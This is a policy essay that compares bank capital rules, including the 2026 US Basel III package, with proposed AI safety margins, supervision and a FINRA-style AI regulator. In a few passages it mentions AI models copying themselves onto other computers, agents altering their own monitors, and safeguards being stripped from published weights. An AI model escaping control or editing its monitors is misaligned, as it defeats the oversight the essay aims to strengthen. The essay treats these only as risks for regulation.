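The lack of an accounting identity weakens any floor built on scores for autonomy or reach. It weakens compute thresholds and compute reserves less, because the hours used and the hours idle must add up to the hours available. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, all of which were either used for training, research or customers, or left idle. If the logs account for only 60 million, an auditor can ask about the other 12 million. But the auditor still can't tell from these totals how dangerous the resulting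 model is.

### Prices and rescuers

Investors reprice a bank's shares and bonds every day, and a sudden fall can alert supervisors before the next set of accounts does. Mehta sees no similar channel for an AI developer's risk. A developer with publicly traded shares also has a daily share price, but its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it and cost the world $50 trillion. The expected cost is $50 billion to the world but only $1 billion to the shareholders. That is 0.1% of the company's value, too little to notice among ordinary price movements.

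Publishing results would therefore achieve less in AI than it did in the 2009 stress test, when investors learned which banks were short of capital. If a regulator named a developer with weak monitoring, its investors might not care much, so the law would have to attach a consequence to the result. Fixed minimums do not depend on investors' reactions. Market discipline was also imperfect in banking. Before 2008, lenders charged large banks too little interest because they expected governments to rescue them.

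Those rescues would not always be possible for an AI developer. A central bank can lend to a bank that has run out of cash, and banks must hold 30 days of liquid assets partly to give the authorities time to arrange help. A government could perhaps arrange for cloud companies to lend chips to a developer in an emergency, so the comparison is still of some use for compute reserves. But no loan can give a developer back control over an AI model that has copied itself onto other people's computers. As Mehta says, this makes the precautions taken beforehand more important.

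### Few failures and little time

Regulators can use centuries of bank failures to set capital requirements, although that record did not prevent the crisis of 2007–2008. AI has no comparable record. This weakens the testing minimum and the capability gap most, and stress tests least, because stress tests assume the disaster happens.

AI changes faster than bank rules do, and this weakens some of the tools more than others. The output floor will have taken 13 years to go from international agreement to full effect in the EU, while Mehta puts AI's capability cycles at weeks to a few quarters. An annual stress test with seven months between the draft scenarios and the final risk models could easily test AI models that developers had already replaced. A minimum that grows automatically with compute keeps up better, at least until better algorithms make compute a poor guide. Unannounced drills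 also keep up, since a regulator can hold one in any week.

### Could the ratios do harm?

Mehta gives the strongest version of the false-assurance objection, which is that the scheme might look as rigorous as bank regulation but lack the conditions that make bank regulation work. Mehta argues that the proposed measures are "estimates layered on estimates", that AI may move too fast for supervisors to exercise judgement, and that the American agency that would run the scheme is not currently inclined to enforce anything.

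A safety scheme could leave people worse off than having no rule if its official-looking rating leads customers to use AI models in more critical settings. Suppose the scheme reduces the chance of a serious failure by 20 per cent in each setting, but the rating increases the number of critical settings by 50 per cent. The expected number of failures then rises by 20 per cent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2).

Mehta answers that the scheme borrows the function of each banking rule, not its form, and that its measures are unfinished and meant to be tested in a pilot. This is a good defence of a research programme, but it works less well for a rule that already decides what developers may deploy, because companies and officials will rely on the numbers before testing is finished.

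Two changes would improve the pilot. First, while it lasts, the regulator could use a score to add safeguards but never to remove any, so a wrong score would waste effort without permitting anything new. Second, the pilot should test whether the scores predict incidents. The exercises Mehta describes would measure things like how quickly people sort incoming reports and adopt fixes, which is useful but can't show that a model with an alignment robustness score of 0.75 is safer than one with 0.62. To test that, a regulator would have to record the scores in advance and see whether low-scoring AI models later caused more incidents for the same amount of use. If they did not, the regulator should drop the score.

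### A larger margin or an outright limit?

The same differences can support the opposite conclusion. If nobody has the data to estimate the risk, a developer's estimate deserves little weight, and if the harm is irreversible, underestimating the risk is especially dangerous. Both points seem to favour crude independent margins even more strongly than in banking. A flat rule also does less harm when information is poor, because its main drawback in banking is that it treats safe and risky banks alike when regulators could have told them apart.

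Engineers have long used margins of this kind where failure would kill people. An aircraft's wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load its makers expect in service, and the regulator sets that factor for all manufacturers. But engineers can also bend a real wing until it breaks. In 2006 a test wing for the Airbus A380 broke slightly below the required load, so Airbus strengthened the design.

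A safety factor protects only against the failure that engineers had in mind. Engineers tested the cabin of the Comet, the first jet airliner, at twice its normal pressure, but two Comets broke up in flight in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal. In AI, outside attackers could similarly test a filter until it fails, but nobody can safely let a model escape to find out when control over it fails.

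Not knowing where danger begins is therefore a reason to take the decision away from the developer, but the regulator can't use that ignorance to work out how large the margin should be. Suppose danger begins at some unknown amount of training compute between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and is equally likely to begin within each tenfold step. A cap at 10²⁸ leaves a 50 per cent chance that danger begins below it. Adding a tenfold margin, which lowers the cap to 10²⁷, still leaves a 25 per cent chance.

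For fraud or service failures, a regulator might accept those odds and lower the cap after the first incidents. After a permanent loss of control, there might be no chance to correct the mistake, so the regulator would have to lower the cap to 10²⁶. A margin that large would ban everything in the uncertain range.

Some American politicians want outright limits. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe AI models.

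These limits do not avoid the measurement problem. Somebody has to decide whether an AI model is unsafe or superintelligent, and if the developer runs the tests, the government is again relying on the developer's estimate. A ban also prevents whatever good the AI would have done, and developers in other countries may keep developing it.

Outright limits make the most sense for a few actions that are easy to recognise and hard to undo, such as publishing the weights of an AI model trained with more than a set amount of compute, or letting AI agents change the systems that monitor them. For harms that start small and give warning, an independent margin seems better, because the margin can be corrected with experience.

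### Who would supervise?

A small office could check compliance with rules about chip counts, testing hours and drills, and such rules leave little room for favouritism. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely. It argues that rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting with principles under close oversight and adding rules as regulators learn more.

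That is roughly the reverse of starting with crude limits. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a regulator can already write rules for what it can count and use principles for the rest. It does mean somebody has to provide the close oversight.

In banking, supervisors serve as resident experts. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banking groups. These teams could demand almost any document, attend meetings and question staff between formal inspections. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* argues that this approach might best manage AI's risks while leaving room for innovation. The approach also fits the proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that laws should cover large developers as companies, not particular AI models or their uses.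 A supervisor assigned to a company would see the AI models that the company never releases.

This is affordable because there are few frontier developers. Teams of 20 at five developers would cost $100 million a year, at $1 million a person. METR's six staff inside Anthropic have had some of the access such a team would need, but none of the legal power.

Supervisors can also know about a problem and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review. Another paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, acknowledges that supervisors hold real power, sometimes with limited accountability, though it says they often use it well. Supervisors who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share its views or hope for a job there. Mehta's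 remedies include a waiting period before officials can join a developer and public disclosure of their private meetings with companies.

Mehta also worries that a government could use its supervisors to spy on developers, demand hidden access to their systems or punish companies it dislikes. The legal remedies would be limits on how officials may use the information they collect, court review, and powers that expire unless legislators renew them.

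The third possibility is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026, and the White House was soon reviewing a similar plan, according to Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They argue that choosing this form was never the hard part.

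The most detailed design is in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Membership in the private body would be compulsory for anyone with an AI model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A levy on compute providers would fund the staff, who could earn far more than civil servants. The supervising agency would have to approve every rule, because American law does not let a private body make binding rules alone. The agency could also write its own rule if the body failed to produce an adequate one.

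Thomas expects companies to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised. That motive should help protect rules that burden some developers more than others. It gives much less protection to a rule that burdens them all equally, since every member would gain if the minimum fell from 1,000 hours of testing to 500. Thomas recognises this danger for the compute threshold for membership, and would have the agency control it instead of the industry body. The same reasoning applies to every number that sets the size of a margin. The industry body could still write the tests and train the testers, where its expertise is most useful.

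Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, likewise gives self-regulation only a narrow role alongside public oversight. A Cato Institute framework would let accredited evaluators test AI models, but a federal agency would make the final decision on whether to block one.

None of this exists yet. A draft executive order to create such a body has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 16 September 2026, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Two weeks later, six companies instead signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor,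 and a board committee that oversees the rest. The auditor would assess whether a company's controls work, but the accord sets no minimum strength for them.

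## Do fixed margins survive pressure to loosen them?

Some fixed margins survive, but often only at the lowest level that countries have agreed on. In March 2026 American regulators proposed to stop accepting banks' own risk models for loans and, in the same package, to lower capital requirements for banks of every size. For the largest banks, the reduction would come from requirements that the United States had added to the international minimum. Anthropic and the EU also loosened or postponed some of their AI rules in 2026.

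### The March 2026 package

The official estimates come from a Federal Reserve staff memo by Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*. They show how much the common equity that banks must have would change, including the effect of the stress test reforms:

| Change | Largest, most international banks | Other large banks | Banks with assets below $100 billion |
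|---|---|---|---|
| New risk-based rules | +1.4% | −6.1% | −7.8% |
| Counting unrealised gains and losses on some securities | Already required | +3.1% | Not required |
| Lower surcharge for systemic importance | −3.8% | None | None |
| Stress test reforms | −2.4% | −2.2% | None |
| Total | −4.8% | −5.2% | −7.8% |

The 4.8 per cent cut in capital requirements for the largest banks is about $42.1 billion, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) also counts the recent cut in the leverage requirement and uses a slightly broader measure of capital. On that basis, requirements for the most systemically important banks fall by 6 per cent, or $60 billion.

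Barr cast the only vote against the package on the Federal Reserve's seven-member board. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's board supported it unanimously, and five banking associations welcomed it (ABA Banking Journal 2026, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*). Large banks still asked for further changes in June (Reuters 2026, *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes*). The Federal Reserve scheduled its final vote for 10 December 2026 (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

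Regulators had recently been moving the other way. When Barr led the Federal Reserve's bank supervision, he twice proposed rules that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements, the first by 19 per cent and the second by 9, according to Banking Dive. The head of supervision changed during that time, but all three versions were based on the same international agreement.

### Correction or erosion?

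Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, argues that regulators were right to raise capital requirements after the financial crisis but went too far for low-risk business. In her view, this limited credit, added costs and pushed lending towards more lightly regulated firms. Her colleague Waller (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, says more generally that capital requirements "are not free".

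One example is mortgage servicing, the business of collecting payments for whoever owns the loan. A bank must currently deduct the value of its servicing rights above a certain limit from its capital, so each additional $10 of rights uses up $10 of capital. The package would instead give these rights a risk weight of 250 per cent, so under a 10.5 per cent capital requirement, the same $10 would require only about $2.60 of capital. The staff also point out that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, adding over $1 trillion, which makes a cut of $42 billion look modest.

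Critics reply that setting capital requirements too low does more harm than setting them too high. Barr (2026), in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, says most studies find that a requirement slightly too high reduces growth a little, while one slightly too low makes crises much more likely. He cites International Monetary Fund research finding that capital of 15 to 23 per cent of risk-weighted assets would have absorbed the losses in most past banking crises in rich countries. Kress, in *Courting Crisis*, a post co-written with the Money and Banking bloggers, calculates that the package would lower the common equity ratio from 13.4 to about 12.9 per cent. Banks also have other kinds of capital, so the gap between that ratio and the 15 to 23 per cent range is smaller than it looks, but these figures give little reason to go lower.

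The two sides disagree most clearly about the surcharge. The Federal Reserve calculates it with an international formula and a stricter American one. The American formula multiplies measures such as a bank's size by fixed numbers, so the surcharge can rise just because the whole economy has grown. The staff propose to adjust the numbers each year for growth and inflation, which seems fair. But the package would also make a one-time cut to the numbers, to offset a gap that has opened between the two formulas since 2019. Barr objects that the formulas are supposed to measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

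The package would also give less weight to short-term wholesale funding, which is money a bank borrows from investors and other firms that can quickly withdraw it. The Federal Reserve had expected this funding to account for 20 per cent of the banks' scores, but it came to about 30 per cent because banks relied on it more than expected. The package would bring the share back to 20 per cent. Barr, by contrast, concludes from the higher share that the danger was bigger than regulators had thought.

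An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. If AI agents became more autonomous than it had expected, a testing requirement based on autonomy would rise, and developers would complain that the requirement was now larger than intended. If the regulator responded by rescaling the formula, it would remove the extra testing just when the agents had become more dangerous.

Checking whether a change raises some requirements as well as lowering others can help distinguish a correction from a loosening. The new rules for the largest banks do both, raising requirements for trading and lowering them for lending. Barr says the rules for other banks mostly copy the parts that lower risk weights and leave out the parts that raise them. Barr and Kress both accept some technical changes to the surcharge, such as smaller steps and yearly averages, so they are not defending every detail of the old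 system.

Several small cuts can also add up. In November 2025, supporters of the lower leverage requirement said it would matter little because the risk-based requirements were strong. Four months later, regulators proposed to reduce the risk-based requirements too. Barr calculates that the earlier cut adds 2.3 percentage points to the fall in requirements at the largest banks' deposit-taking subsidiaries. The staff memo does give a combined figure for the largest banks, but in a footnote.

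It is too early to know what banks will do with the freed capital. Kress notes that the largest American banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026 and blames deregulation, although the March package was then only a proposal. In October, Bowman said banks were using the lower leverage requirement to hold more Treasuries, which was one aim of the change (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*).

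### Independence and size are separate choices

The proposed American rules for loans would make the safety margin smaller but more independent of banks' own judgement. They would cut the largest banks' risk-weighted assets for credit risk by about 15 per cent compared with the current standardised approach. A bank could not lower the new figure through its own view of its borrowers, except by rating company loans investment grade.

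Bowman describes ending the use of banks' own credit risk models as the package's biggest departure from the international standard, and says it leaves American banks with higher charges than their foreign peers. That may be right, but the 15 per cent figure compares the proposal with the current American rule, not with foreign rules. An AI regulator could similarly replace a developer's own testers with independent ones and halve the hours of testing. This would reduce the developer's influence over the result, but the shorter test might also find fewer problems.

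In the EU, the argument is about the output floor. The European Commission has consulted on the floor's future, and banking groups want to keep its temporary exceptions. In December 2025, the European Central Bank proposed simplifying the EU's capital rules without making banks less resilient or departing from the Basel agreement.

The exceptions can shrink the margin without changing the official figure of 72.5 per cent. Under the exception for some unrated companies, a loan of 100 adds 47.1 to the floor instead of 72.5. Making this exception permanent would lower the floor for such loans by 35 per cent.

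Barr fears that the American package could start a "race to the bottom" between countries. Some evidence supports this. The EU has already postponed the Basel rules for trading risk twice, until 2027, because the United States had not adopted its own version.

### Lending that moved outside the rules

Bowman's argument about lending by less regulated firms is partly right. Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and colleagues (2018) found in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* that non-bank lenders' share of new American mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They attribute about 60 per cent of this growth to heavier regulation of banks and about 30 per cent to better technology. They count lawsuits and closer supervision as regulation, along with capital requirements, so capital requirements alone had a smaller effect.

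Kress objects that banks' share of all credit to households and businesses rose between 2011 and 2016, while their capital requirements were going up. Banks could still have lost mortgages while gaining other business, and the recovery from the crisis may have helped them regardless of the rules. But Kress's figures count against the broader claim that higher capital requirements drive lending in general out of banks.

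When risky lending moves from banks to funds with little debt, the funds' investors bear the losses from defaults and depositors do not. But the risk can return to the banks if they lend to the funds. By the second half of 2025, American banks had promised more than $2.6 trillion of credit to other financial firms, according to Barr. Suppose a bank stops making a risky loan of 100 and instead lends 80 to a fund that makes it. The bank is safer, because the fund's investors bear the first 20 of losses, but it could still lose the other 80. Barr and Kress would respond by regulating the other lenders more, while Bowman would loosen the rules for banks.

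AI developers have at least three similar ways around a limit on deployment:

- **Using an AI model only inside the company.** A rule that applies at release does not cover a model that never goes on sale, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The risk can return here too, since an internal model may write code for the public product. A regulator could require outside testing when training passes a compute threshold, whether or not the developer plans a release. Developers would then save no testing by keeping a model internal.
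- **Publishing the weights.** A developer cannot take published weights back, and under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵, far more than it usually takes to strip out safeguards. The testing therefore has to come before publication.
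- **Moving to another jurisdiction.** A regulator can apply its rules to everyone who sells in its market, as the EU does, but it has little power over a developer that stays out of that market. Harm from such a developer's AI model can still cross the border.

There is no good evidence yet of how much developers keep strong AI models to themselves, or give them away, in order to avoid rules. They also have commercial reasons to do either. A strict margin that applied only to public releases would give them another reason to keep models internal, much as capital rules gave banks a reason to leave some mortgages to others.

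### How AI commitments loosened

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities were growing faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. The February 2026 version replaced this promise with regular risk reports and roadmaps of planned safety work. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

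Anthropic's stated reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if careless ones carried on. The careful developer would fall behind and lose its influence and its ability to study the most capable AI models. This argument is serious. A promise that a company is likely to break under pressure offers little protection, and withdrawing it beforehand may be more honest. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing.

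After dropping the promise, the company still delayed training for six weeks, but outsiders can no longer point to a condition that obliges it to stop.

Anthropic also made its change through a different process from the one American bank regulators followed. The regulators had to publish a proposal, estimate its effect and take comments for three months, and a dissenting governor could put the cost at $60 billion. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly but didn't need permission from anyone outside the company. Its margin had never been measured in any unit, so nobody could say by what percentage it had shrunk.

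The EU postponed part of its AI Act. Duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July moved the main date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There was a practical reason to wait, because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and it left the duties for the most capable general-purpose AI models in force. It is therefore weak evidence that the EU is giving up on regulating frontier AI, though it shows how easily a missing standard can delay a rule.

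### Who can afford to comply

Fixed costs often burden small firms the most. Bowman told Congress in December 2026 that some bank rules use dollar thresholds that regulators have not updated in four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Inflation gradually brings small banks under rules meant for bigger ones. The Federal Reserve plans to adjust such thresholds every five years.

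Loosening a rule can favour large firms too. In his dissent from the leverage cut, Barr argues that the cut helps the biggest banks grow at the expense of community and regional ones (Federal Reserve, 2025). Whether a rule protects small competitors depends on which costs it imposes and on whom.

Suppose an AI developer spends $5 million a year on writing a safety framework, reporting incidents and employing lawyers. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. California addresses this disparity by requiring frameworks only from developers above a revenue threshold.

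A testing minimum that grows with compute is much fairer. In the earlier example, an AI model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations needed 1,000 hours of independent testing, which would cost $500,000 at an assumed $500 an hour. Training the model would take about 140 million chip-hours, or $280 million at $2 each, so the testing adds about 0.2 per cent. A developer that uses half as much compute pays half as much for testing. Large developers might still outbid small ones for the best testers, but a regulator could prevent this by assigning testers itself.

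An AI compute threshold is harder to adjust over time than a dollar threshold, because cheaper chips are a reason to raise it and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. An automatic yearly increase would account only for cheaper chips.

### What has lasted

The minimum of 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets dates from 1988, and the March 2026 package does not change it. The new American leverage requirement likewise cannot fall below the international minimum of 3 per cent. Foreign regulators can easily compare a single percentage, and they can refuse to treat a country's banks as sound if that country sets a lower one. Barr gives this as a reason to adopt the Basel standards.

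International agreement does not protect every rule from being loosened. By Barr's count, the package falls short of the Basel standard in more than 20 material ways, including the treatment of trading risk, where it turns a floor into a cap. These details are much harder to explain to the public than a drop from 8 per cent to 7 would be. A minimum can also become a target. Regulators defended several of the American cuts as removing excess capital above the minimum, so a minimum that starts too low may stay too low for decades.

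The practice of publishing figures has also lasted. The Federal Reserve still releases each bank's stress test results, as it did in 2009. Stopping would be hard because investors would suspect bad news. Publication did not prevent the 2026 package, but it let critics show what would be lost under it.

The limits on dividends and bonuses have survived because they apply automatically when a bank's capital falls into its buffer, so no official has to single out a bank and defend the decision. The Federal Reserve's power to block dividends over a bank's planning did depend on such decisions, and it lasted only from 2011 to 2020.

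Lowering the number that triggers an automatic limit weakens the limit. A bank with a capital ratio of 10.2 per cent and a requirement of 10.5 per cent must restrict its payouts. If its requirement falls by the average 4.8 per cent, to 10.0 per cent, the restriction disappears without anyone changing the rule on dividends.

An AI regulator could copy the automatic limit fairly directly. A rule could bar a developer from adding customers or paying executive bonuses until it had completed its required outside testing. To make the rule harder to weaken, the law could fix the minimum number of testing hours and require the regulator to publish an estimate of the combined effect before changing how it counts them.
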